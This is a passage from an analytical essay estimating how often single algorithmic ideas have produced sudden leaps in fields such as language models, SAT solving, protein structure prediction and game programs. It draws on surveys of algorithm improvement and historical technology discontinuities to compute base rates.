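"Everything else" includes a factor of two, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The statistical study's estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times as large as the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces or errors in their curves could explain the difference. For someone with little computing power, algorithms had improved by a factor of only about 20, which is less than the gain from hardware over ten years.

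### How far to trust the extrapolation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this result as conclusive. Its appendix argues that economists should stop treating algorithmic progress as a simple multiplier on computing power, since some improvements may help only while computing power keeps growing. The exact figures, however, are not conclusive. The experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the researchers extended the curves to 10²² FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute used in the largest LSTM run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an extrapolation of that size as heroic.

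The total is very sensitive to the slopes of the curves. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every version. A bigger worry is that the LSTM might have done better with more careful tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

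The finding that other changes to model design added little is better supported, because separate work reached similar conclusions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with every combination of seven transformer designs and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better designs reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7, and better text reduced it by a factor of 12. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reviewed the evidence and guessed that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 amount to less than a factor of ten.

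Better data can't be a single insight, because collecting it involves thousands of decisions about what to keep. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, though new methods have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb worse text. They also point out that much of the work on model design went into keeping very large training runs stable. That work doesn't measurably save compute at small scale, but the large runs would have failed without it.

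Mixture-of-experts may be a third scale-dependent idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with computing power. If the studies are right, some of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to scale-independent improvements should be attributed to mixture-of-experts.

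### Recent estimates and reasoning models

Newer estimates of the overall rate are mostly higher and still vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports a published range of three to 60 times less computing power each year. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rate of about six times a year, but the paper's data cover too narrow a range of scales to show whether the gains depend on scale. Epoch AI guesses ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and 50.

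Epoch AI also explains why such a high rate is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs aren't that different. Better data and gains that depend on scale could explain some of the gap. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because AI abilities kept improving over a year in which training runs hardly grew, according to Epoch AI.

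Prices are an even less reliable guide to progress in algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that the price of using a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of between nine and 900 a year. That drop also reflects cheaper hardware, changes in companies' pricing, and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one.

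Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, by rewarding them when the final answer is correct. Forethought thinks this was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that it improved performance on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. That equals about two years of progress if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or one year if they become ten times as efficient, so it was not a leap by this measure.

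But a single factor may not describe the gain from reasoning well. Reasoning models use much more computing power for each answer, which a measure based on training leaves out. Byrnes puts reasoning among the changes that can't be expressed as efficiency, because they let a model do something different rather than do the same thing with less computing power. As with AlexNet's missing jump, there is no meaningful factor to report if no realistic amount of extra training would have brought the older kind of model to the new score.

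Forethought suspects that the gain from reasoning training also depends on scale. A model has to solve some problems by luck before developers can reward it for solving them, and small models rarely do. Nobody has yet measured how the gain changes with scale.

### Sudden idea, gradual gain

By Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, progress in language models came from a few ideas rather than many, with two changes producing 88% of the gain and one of them alone producing 72%. But most developers saw steady improvement, because the computing power used for the largest models was growing four- or fivefold each year. A series of ever larger modern transformers gets about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows only a single twofold gain, from mixture-of-experts, when compared with an ordinary transformer.

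Both readings can be right. Whether there was a leap depends on how much of the gain arrived at once in 2017, and the estimates differ by a factor of ten. The third column below uses the average rate of progress that Ho and colleagues found for the whole period. The last column shows how slow earlier progress must have been for the gain to equal at least ten years of it.

| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Size | Years of progress at the average rate | A leap if earlier progress was below |
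|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, all models | 7.2× | 2.0 | 22% a year |
| Hernandez and Brown, against Google's 2016 translator | 9× | 2.2 | 25% a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 scale | 77× | 4.4 | 54% a year |

The last estimate compares the transformer with an LSTM that has no attention, so it includes gains that translation systems already had by 2016. The first two estimates are better measures of the sudden part of the gain. Translation systems had apparently been getting more than twice as efficient each year before 2017, which would make the transformer's gain worth only about two years of progress, but that rate comes from only two comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues used an LSTM design that was available in 2012 and cite evidence that most later variants brought little benefit. If language models had improved as slowly as this suggests, even a sevenfold gain could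 have been a leap.

The transformer is the best example so far of a single insight accounting for most of a field's progress. The idea is simple to state (drop recurrence and let every word draw directly on every other), but nobody has shown which part of the original design makes it improve faster with scale. It probably wasn't a leap when it appeared, since its advantage was modest in small experiments and grew over the following years as companies paid for larger models. A future idea's advantage might also look modest at first. AlexNet brought a more visible jump, but it combined mostly old ideas, and the record before 2012 is too short to say how many years of progress the jump was worth.

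## Surveys of many algorithms and technologies at once

In 2010, scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Their evidence came from linear programming. Sherry and Thompson recount in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped it up by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. But people talk about linear programming partly because it improved so much, and the same is true of most of the fields covered so far. To find out how often algorithms jump in general, researchers have to choose cases for reasons other than how much they improved.

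### Smooth averages, uneven gains

Grace's 2013 report covers SAT solving, games, factoring, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms were typically 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware. Most of her curves are fairly smooth on a scale of years. Gains varied a lot from year to year but were rarely zero.

Progress has been much more uneven on individual problems than on average. Grace compared the best times on 189 SAT competition problems in contests held two years apart. The average time fell by 19% a year, but the reductions for single problems were spread almost evenly from nothing to nearly 100%, and a few problems took longer. Times fell most on the hardest problems, by 24% a year, compared with 9% for the easiest.

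The sharpest jumps in Grace's report are in a table of solving times collected by Marques-Silva, one of GRASP's creators. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, the year GRASP came out. That speedup of about 16,000 times would be a leap on that problem unless solvers had already been more than doubling in speed every year. No solver up to 1998 could solve another problem, which took 2.9 seconds in 2001, the year Chaff came out. A third was still unsolved in 2001. However, Marques-Silva chose the problems to show how fast solvers had improved, and Grace couldn't tell which computers the solvers ran on.

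Her other curves with visible jumps are those for chess ratings (in 2008), CPLEX releases (some brought more than five times as much progress as others) and image recognition (in 2012). Physics simulations may belong on the list too. She quotes a report crediting better algorithms with a ten-million-fold speedup in simulating simple models of magnets, on top of a thousandfold gain from faster computers between 1970 and 1995. The report argued for funding such simulations, and it doesn't show whether the gain was sudden.

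Grace chose fields where progress was easy to measure, and she warns that well-known problems may be the ones that improved unusually fast. Her evidence on machine learning also became outdated quickly. She quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in May 2012, five months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, that programs for vision and language tend to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly.

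### Problems from the textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021) took the problems for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* from textbooks. They picked 11 branches of computer science that leading universities teach, and one textbook from each branch for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They included every problem that a textbook author had thought important enough to discuss and that at least one research paper had addressed. They then searched more than 1,137 papers for improvements. The result was 113 "families", each containing all the algorithms for one problem.

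They compared how many steps each algorithm needs in the worst case as the input size, *n*, grows. They didn't time any programs. If an algorithm needs about *n*² steps, doubling the input quadruples the work.

One of their families is the maximum subarray problem, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −8, that stretch is 4, −1, 6, which sums to 9. The obvious method adds up the numbers between every possible start and end, which takes about *n*³ steps. Ulf Grenander, who posed the problem in 1977, soon reduced this to *n*². A program can do that by keeping a running total as it extends each stretch, instead of adding up each one from scratch.

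Michael Shamos then found a method that takes about *n* log *n* steps. It splits the list in half, finds the best stretch in each half, and checks for a better one that crosses the middle. It handles each half the same way, down to single numbers. A list of a million numbers can be halved about 20 times, and each round of halving takes about a million steps, so the total is about 20 million steps. In 1982 Jay Kadane's method needed only a single pass through the list. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it falls below zero, and remembers the highest total so far.

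| Method | Steps for a million numbers | Time at a billion steps a second | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years | – |
| *n*² | 10¹² | 17 minutes | 1,000,000× |
| *n* log *n* | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds | 50,000× |
| *n* | 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds | 20× |

The gain from *n*² to *n* log *n* is about 100-fold for a list of a thousand numbers and 33-million-fold for a list of a billion. Sherry and Thompson therefore report their results separately for three problem sizes.

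| Problem size | Improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% a year | 18% |
| One million | 15% a year | 30% |
| One billion | 28% a year | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families hardly improved at any input size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Most of that 14% began with an exponential algorithm, whose number of steps multiplies each time the input grows by one, and later got a polynomial one, whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of the input size, *n*. When *n* is 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ and *n*³ is a million. In 1971, for example, Donald Knuth cut the work of designing the best search tree (a way of arranging items so that the most popular are quickest to find) from exponential to *n*³. T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to *n* log *n* the same year.

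An earlier version of the study used 128 families and found nearly the same shares, so the results don't depend much on how the researchers separated one problem from another.

### Large but infrequent

Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth improvement of hardware with the "large, but infrequent" improvements in algorithms. The average algorithm family improved only 1.44 times after its first algorithm. This looks like strong evidence that single ideas have produced leaps, since Kadane's method can be stated in a sentence and most of these algorithms had one or two inventors.

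But most of these gains have no earlier trend to compare them with. The maximum subarray problem went from its first algorithm to its best in five years, and the search tree problem did so in one. The first algorithm was often a brute-force method that nobody would have used on a million items, so nobody actually waited the 32 years shown in the table above. These cases resemble the first scooter, which AI Impacts excludes because any progress from zero looks infinitely fast.

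Sherry and Thompson's yearly rates are more useful as base rates. From 1940 to 2019, a problem whose best method took about *n*³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of getting a method that took about *n*². A problem at *n*² had a 0.5% chance per year of getting a method that took about *n*. At those rates, the average wait is about 65 years to go from *n*³ to *n*² and 200 years to go from *n*² to *n*.

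Future rates may be lower than these. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 64% of the surveyed algorithms already match the theoretical minimum number of steps. No insight can further slow the growth of worst-case running time for the problems they solve.

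Rome and colleagues studied how much memory algorithms need, using a slightly larger set of 118 problems and more than 800 algorithms. For nearly 80% of the problems, nobody had improved on the first algorithm's memory use in this theoretical sense, in large part because the first algorithm usually needed little memory already.

Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, used the same 118 problems to study how much faster a program can run if its answer only has to be close to the best one. They found relevant approximate methods for 28 problems, and a significant theoretical improvement for about a fifth of the 118. At the problem sizes they tested, 85–90% of the problems got no noticeable speedup, several gained more than 1,000% a year, and very few fell in between.

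In all three surveys, many problems showed little or no improvement. The share ranged from just under half for running time to 85–90% for approximation. However, the surveys are not fully independent evidence, because they share nearly all their problems and one author, Neil Thompson.

### When worst-case theory misleads

Counting steps in the worst case can miss most of the progress that users notice. Sherry and Thompson don't count replacing one exponential algorithm with a faster exponential one as an improvement, because neither can handle a very large input. Every known SAT algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, so clause learning would not count as an improvement under this rule. Khachiyan's method for linear programs would count as one of the transformative improvements, even though it was too slow to be useful.

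The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops, can be much easier in practice than in the worst case. Every known exact method takes at least exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson use it as an example of a problem that can be infeasible with only 100 stops. But Li and colleagues mention that researchers have solved a case with 85,900 stops exactly, using 136 years of processor time and some analysis tailored to that case. A worst-case problem of that size would have been infeasible.

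Step counts can also make an algorithm look better than it is, because they normally leave out constant multipliers. A method that takes 1,000,000*n* steps appears better than one that takes *n*², even though it is slower for any input smaller than a million. For example, the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd matrix multiplication algorithm and its successors have such large constants that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of them.

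Sherry and Thompson tested whether this was common by reconstructing the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Including the constants made almost no difference. That is reassuring, but the algorithms they couldn't reconstruct may be the complicated ones, which are most likely to have large constants.

The study also leaves out approximate answers, parallel computing and quantum algorithms. It does not cover AlphaFold, chess engines or neural networks, so the progress it describes has little in common with most recent work on AI.

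### Ships, bombs and telegraph cables

AI Impacts researchers looked for possible jumps across technology in general, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They then found historical data for 38 trends (37 in one summary) in about 21 areas, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. Because they went looking for jumps, they describe their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

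*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five more that clearly brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the researchers' best guess at the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure to mean much.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Likely reason |
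|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Egypt's first colossal stone building |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A much faster cable |
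| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes could finally fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 | A very busy crossing and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending |
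| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | Rockets could finally fly far enough |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Few of these jumps came from a single new idea. The transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, extended a technology that already worked on land. The nuclear chain reaction is the best candidate for a single insight, since it can be stated in one sentence and the bomb depends on it. But turning it into a weapon cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace says she hasn't answered whether insights cause more jumps than familiar kinds of improvement do.

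The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Early planes flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest liners, but they couldn't cross an ocean. Their speed and range both increased over the next 16 years. By the time they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, they were about four times as fast as ships, and all the improvement in speed showed up in the transatlantic record at once. If the first plane had been able to make the crossing in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when SAT solvers, after years of getting faster, first solve a hard problem within the time limit.

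The size of this jump depends as much on the shape of the earlier trend as AlphaFold's did. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that pattern applied to all ships, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Only two of the 38 trends, chess ratings and image recognition, measure software, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. Two cases provide little evidence about software in particular, and the investigation considered only one measure of each.

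### How often technologies jump

On average, each of AI Impacts' trends had a large, clear jump about once every thousand years. These jumps were so big that they made up about 14% of the total progress in a trend. AI Impacts also gives a rate of 0.02% a year when it pools the years from every trend, but warns that long ancient periods with hardly any data strongly affect this figure. A yearly base rate that includes such periods is therefore unreliable.

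The number of jumps varied greatly with what was measured. The 16 trends that track a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six that track how well a product does its main job, such as how much cotton a person can clean in a day, averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. This may be because people work steadily on whatever matters most to them, which leaves fewer easy gains for a newcomer to make all at once, but six trends are too few to confirm that.

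Jumps also tended to be followed by faster progress. The pace of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, progress will often remain fast in the years after a jump.

Grace could be wrong about individual events, since the data are often poor and she used her own judgment to decide which jumps were clear. She thinks more work might change one or two of the ten entries in her list, but would be surprised if it changed more than three. Four of the ten involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so they aren't fully independent.

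A less selective sample than AI Impacts' had proportionally fewer jumps. *a prior for technological discontinuities* describes 50 technologies chosen in a roughly random way. Between four and 12 of them (8–24%) had a big discontinuity, depending on how strictly one counts. In AI Impacts' sample, 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. The post also estimates that technologies that ever have a discontinuity have around a 1% chance of one each year. But its author sorted the technologies into broad groups by judgement instead of measuring each trend, so "big" may not mean the same thing in the two surveys.

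### Steps or smooth curves

Researchers who study innovation disagree about whether technologies normally improve smoothly. *Technological evolution and radical* (2005) summarises a study of 14 technologies in four markets, which found long periods without improvement followed by sharp gains. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) uses this pattern in a forecasting model called Step and Wait. AIwire (2013) reports that the model tracked technologies in six markets more accurately than models that assume smooth growth, such as Moore's law.

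Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) describe the opposite pattern, in which each technology improves by a constant percentage each year, though the percentage differs greatly between technologies. They say that reliable measurements exist for more than 30 technologies. They also cite Farmer and Lafond, who found that long-term trends fluctuate randomly around an exponential curve.

Both patterns can fit the same history. A performance record changes only when someone produces something better, so it always advances in steps, but small, frequent steps look smooth over a long period. A technology that stands still for years and then catches up with its earlier trend in a day has taken a step, but it scores zero by AI Impacts' method. Evidence that technologies advance in steps is therefore evidence of leaps only if the steps are much larger than the progress the trend predicted for the waits before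 them.

### What computing power leaves for ideas

Thompson and colleagues asked how much of the progress in five fields computing power can explain. They plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power, fitted a straight line, and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

| Field | Data points | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
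| Chess | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | 18–22 | 73–94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 | 85% |

This method can't separate two causes that grow together, so the remaining variation, 12% in chess and 51% in Go, doesn't measure how much ideas contributed. If each year computing power doubled and added 25 Elo points, and better algorithms added another 25, ratings would rise by exactly 50 points with every doubling. Computing power would then statistically explain 100% of the variation despite causing only half of the improvement.

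Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power causes better performance, since engineers test whether it helps before they pay for it. The US weather agency, for instance, can let a forecast run for twice as long as usual to see whether it gets more accurate. Such tests show that computing power matters, but not that better algorithms contributed only the remainder of the improvement. For chess, Hippke estimated hardware's share at 30–50% by experimenting with old and new engines.

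Some of the data are also sparse. The researchers found usable figures on computing power for only five systems in around 200 papers on protein structure prediction. They planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and the third had implausible ones.

The study is more informative about sudden gains. A program with a brilliant new idea and ordinary hardware would appear far above the fitted line. The typical distance from the line was 180 Elo points in chess and 396 in Go, each equal to a little under five years of progress at the study's average rates. In three-day weather forecasts, where the typical error fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit between 1972 and 2017, the typical distance was 0.19 degrees, or about three years of progress. A leap equal to ten years of progress could be hard to distinguish from this scatter, especially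 in the two games, but a leap of a hundred years would be obvious.

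## How often single ideas produced leaps across the cases

AI Impacts examined only two trends in software, and Sherry and Thompson counted theoretical steps instead of timing programs. The six fields covered earlier have records of programs that people ran, so their leaps can be counted directly.

| Field | Candidate | Year | Size of the gain | Years of earlier progress | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
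| SAT solving | Watched literals and a new guessing rule, added to clause learning (Chaff) | 2001 | 10–100× | 11–89 | Leap, but not from one idea |
| | Several changes (Kissat) | 2020 | 31 more problems | 4–11 | No clear leap |
| Linear programming | Interior-point method | 1984 | 50×, never verified | 41 | Unconfirmed |
| Integer programming | Backlog of theory (CPLEX 6.5) | 1998 | Over 10× | 4–9 | Bundle, no leap |
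| Factoring | Quadratic sieve | 1981 | 50 to 116 digits in a decade | 12 | Single insight, gradual |
| | Number field sieve | 1990 | Nearly 7× | 2 | No leap |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold | 2018 | 18.9 points | 2–19 | Bundle, weak case for a leap |
| | AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 28.1 points | 1–38 | Leap from a bundle |
| Game programs | Monte Carlo tree search (Go) | 2006 | About 6 ranks in six years | 0–10 | Single insight, gradual |
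| | AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero | 2015–17 | 14 stones | 9–12 | Borderline leap from a bundle |
| | Learned evaluation (chess) | 2017–20 | 52–100 Elo points | 1–2 | No leap |
| Neural networks | AlexNet | 2012 | 9 points fewer errors | Unknown | Bundle, no measured leap |
| | Batch normalization | 2015 | 14× | 5 | No leap |
| | Transformer | 2017 | 7–77× | 2–4 | Single insight, probably no leap |

The ranges in the fifth column come mostly from using different earlier trends for comparison. Alpha-beta pruning and Shor's algorithm are missing from the table because nobody has been able to measure their effect as a number of years of progress.

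No row in the table combines a single insight with a confirmed leap. Most of the ideas that can be stated in one sentence led to gains slowly, and most of the sudden gains came from several ideas at once.

### Rules for counting

Here, a gain counts as sudden if it arrived with a single release or contest, or within about two years. That includes AlphaFold 2 and the AlphaGo programs but excludes Monte Carlo tree search and the quadratic sieve. If two earlier trends lead to different answers, the longer one is used. Gains that came largely from new hardware don't count, and neither does the idea that started a field.

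The strict rule counts an event only if it was sudden, rested on a single insight and was worth at least ten years of progress. The middle rule drops the single-insight requirement, so it counts every leap. The loose rule counts any sudden gain of at least tenfold, however few years of progress it was worth.

Gains in protein scores and chess ratings aren't measured as multiples, so under the loose rule they qualify if they would otherwise have required ten times as much computing power. That is 6.7 points in protein structure prediction and 242 Elo points in chess, based on the relationships that Thompson and colleagues found. In Go it is roughly 330 Elo points, at 100 points for each doubling of the number of simulated games.

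No cases qualify under the strict count. Three qualify under the middle count: Chaff, AlphaFold 2 and, generously, the AlphaGo programs. The loose count adds CPLEX 6.5, the first AlphaFold and batch normalization, for a total of six. I excluded the tenfold saving on RSA-260 because some of it came from GPUs, and the transformer because the best estimates of its sudden gain are seven- to ninefold.

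To calculate a rate, we also need the number of opportunities for a leap, measured in field-years (one field observed for one year). Usable records begin in 1996 for SAT solving, 1988 for linear and integer programming, 1970 for factoring, 1994 for protein structure, 1984 for game programs and 2010 for neural networks. Up to 2026, the total is 30 + 38 + 56 + 32 + 42 + 16 = 214 field-years.

### From a count to a probability

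Suppose, as an illustration, that someone finds 3 events in 200 field-years, a rate of 1.5% a year. A count this small could easily differ from the true average by chance. If events happen independently at a constant rate, a standard method (the Jeffreys interval) gives a 95% interval of 0.85 to 8.0 events for the true average. Dividing by 200 gives a rate of about 0.4% to 4% a year.

At a yearly rate *r*, the chance of at least one event in ten years is

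$$1-e^{-10r}.$$

For the illustration this is 14%, with an interval from 4% to 33%. The same arithmetic gives these results for the real counts:

| Rule | Events | Rate per field-year | 95% interval | Chance in one field in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: a leap from a single insight | 0 | 0% | 0–1.2% | 0–11% |
| Middle: any leap | 3 | 1.4% | 0.4–3.7% | 13% (4–31%) |
| Loose: any sudden tenfold gain | 6 | 2.8% | 1.2–5.8% | 24% (11–44%) |

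Single ideas could still produce leaps even where the count is zero. If the true rate were 1% a year, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing no leaps in 214 field-years. The last column applies to one field chosen in advance. At the middle rate, the chance that at least one of the six fields has a leap within ten years is 57%, so someone who follows many fields should expect to see leaps fairly often.

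These intervals are probably too narrow, because advances tend to cluster. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, including protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 lap times. New records came in bursts separated by long waits. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

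Their model shows how strong this effect can be. If a task has had *n* attempts, the last *Q* of them without a record, the chance that the next record is at least *w* attempts away is roughly

$$\frac{1}{w/n+1}\times\frac{1}{w/Q+1}.$$

After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next record takes at least 100 more is 8% if the last record came 10 attempts ago, and 61% if it came 200 attempts ago. If records came at a constant rate, the time since the last one would make no difference.

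Clustering also makes totals harder to predict. If records were independent, the variance in the number of records would be no larger than the average. Yin and Wang found that the variance grows roughly as the square of the average, so some tasks advance far faster than others in the same field. They count all records, including small ones, and measure waits in attempts instead of years, so we can't use their results to calculate corrected intervals for leaps. But their results are a reason to think the intervals should be at least as wide as those in the table.

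The bursts are not evidence that radical ideas are common. In the model, an innovator either starts from scratch or improves one component of the best solution so far. The model's main predictions stay the same even if nobody starts from scratch, because each successful improvement moves the search to a new component where gains are still easy.

### How much the choices matter

Other reasonable choices change the middle count as follows:

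| Choice | Events | Field-years | Rate | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 214 | 1.4% | 13% |
| Metrics and trends least favourable to leaps | 0 | 214 | 0% | – |
| Metrics and trends most favourable to leaps | 10 | 214 | 4.7% | 37% |
| Earlier starting dates | 3 | 337 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Every field from 2000 (neural networks from 2010) | 3 | 146 | 2.1% | 19% |
| Earlier starting dates, plus one founding idea per field | 9 | 337 | 2.7% | 23% |

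The number of leaps depends most on the choice of metric and trend. All three leaps disappear if Chaff is measured on the Time Leap problems, AlphaFold 2 is compared with the trend of the few years before it, and the Go trend starts in 2012 instead of 2015. On some measures, the first AlphaFold, the 1998 CPLEX release and Kissat also count as leaps. AlexNet, the transformer, the number field sieve and the 2022 gain in predicting protein complexes would count too if earlier progress was slow enough, but nobody has measured that progress well.

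Whether an idea for neural networks counts as a leap can also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment in which the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks was 20 to 50 times at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. That figure falls between their own results for small models and their extrapolation to larger ones. The transformer could therefore pass or fail the loose rule depending on the size of network considered.

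Whether a jump is measured against a long or a short trend probably matters in many fields. Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) reports that faster progress just before a famous advance often shrank or eliminated the jump that AI Impacts had expected to measure. The laser of 1960, for example, followed intense new light sources in the 1930s and 1940s, which came after a long period of slow progress. Korzekwa hasn't tested the pattern statistically, but AlphaFold 2 fits it, having followed several years of rapid gains.

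The earlier starting dates in the table are the early 1960s for SAT solving, 1947 for linear programming, 1957 for chess and 1989 for neural networks, with the other two fields unchanged. Together they add 123 years in which nobody kept good records, so a leap could have gone unnoticed. Starting in 2000 biases the rate upward, because the count then begins just before Chaff. Wider surveys are even more sensitive to the starting date. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the average wait from a technology's first mention to its first big jump is 1,055 years, or a chance of about 0.1% a year. Leaving out printing and starting no earlier than 1750 cuts the wait to 88 years, or about 1% a year.

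Including founding ideas would change the strict count the most. If each field began with one idea that counted as a leap, the count would rise from zero to six, or 1.8% a year over the longer period. AI Impacts treats such beginnings separately because every measure that starts at zero presumably has exactly one. Counting them would therefore make the total depend more on how many fields someone has listed than on how often an established field jumps. But they belong in the count if the question is how often a new idea opens up a new ability.

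### Comparison with the wide surveys

AI Impacts found that a trend has about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any given year. None of the six fields has a confirmed jump of that size, which is unsurprising because 214 field-years would produce only 0.2 of them on average at that rate.

The comparison is rougher for smaller jumps. AI Impacts measured 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, whether or not they were clear, and 14 that were both large and clear. If the yearly rate rises in proportion, it is about 0.6%, which is within the interval for the middle count. Sherry and Thompson's rates for textbook algorithms are similar, at 0.5% to 1.55% a year for the two kinds of improvement described earlier. However, those improvements can be millionfold in theory, and many came before anyone needed them.

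The loose rule's tenfold threshold would matter much less in theoretical surveys than in the six fields. Raising it to a thousandfold would remove most of the gains in the six fields but would hardly change the results of Li and colleagues, who found very few medium-sized gains.

Benchmark records show how often an improvement is unusually large. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Improvements tended to shrink as records accumulated, but their sizes varied so much that the range expected to contain 95% of them spanned a factor of about 54. They estimate that an improvement ten times the recent size happens at most about once in 50 records. AI Impacts reports a similar frequency across technology in general, where 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps.

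The yearly rate of leaps implied by Erdil and Sevilla's figure depends heavily on how often new records are set. If a benchmark gets one new record a year, an improvement ten times the usual size is worth about ten years of progress, and the rate of leaps is at most about 2% a year. If it gets three a year, the same improvement is worth little more than three years and isn't a leap. The fit also covers all kinds of improvements, including those from larger computers. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence in this area "highly limited".

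### Were these the right fields to count?

A long, clean record may be a sign of smooth progress. People keep measuring progress on a problem only while it remains unsolved and interesting. Nobody holds an annual contest for the maximum subarray problem, because it went from its first method to the best possible one in five years. If many problems are solved that quickly, a list of fields with long records will contain too few leaps.

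Choosing cases because they are famous creates the opposite bias. Protein structure prediction appears in discussions like this one largely because of AlphaFold, and Go largely because of AlphaGo. The wide surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts (2019), for example, drew its cases from around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped.

Measurements fail to confirm many of the jumps people think they remember. A commenter who worked on the AI Impacts survey compared it with the post *a prior for technological discontinuities*. Eight of the post's 50 technologies were also in the survey. The post lists seven of them as plausible big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three of the eight. If the same share of the post's 12 big jumps were confirmed, about 9% of the 50 technologies would have one, instead of 24%.

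Grace advises putting more trust in contests and other comparisons that people planned before they knew the results. Of the six fields, chess ratings and factoring records come closest to this, since people kept both for decades for their own sake. Together they cover 98 field-years with no leap, which gives an interval of 0–2.6% a year. This interval includes the middle rate of 1.4%, so it doesn't show which bias is larger.

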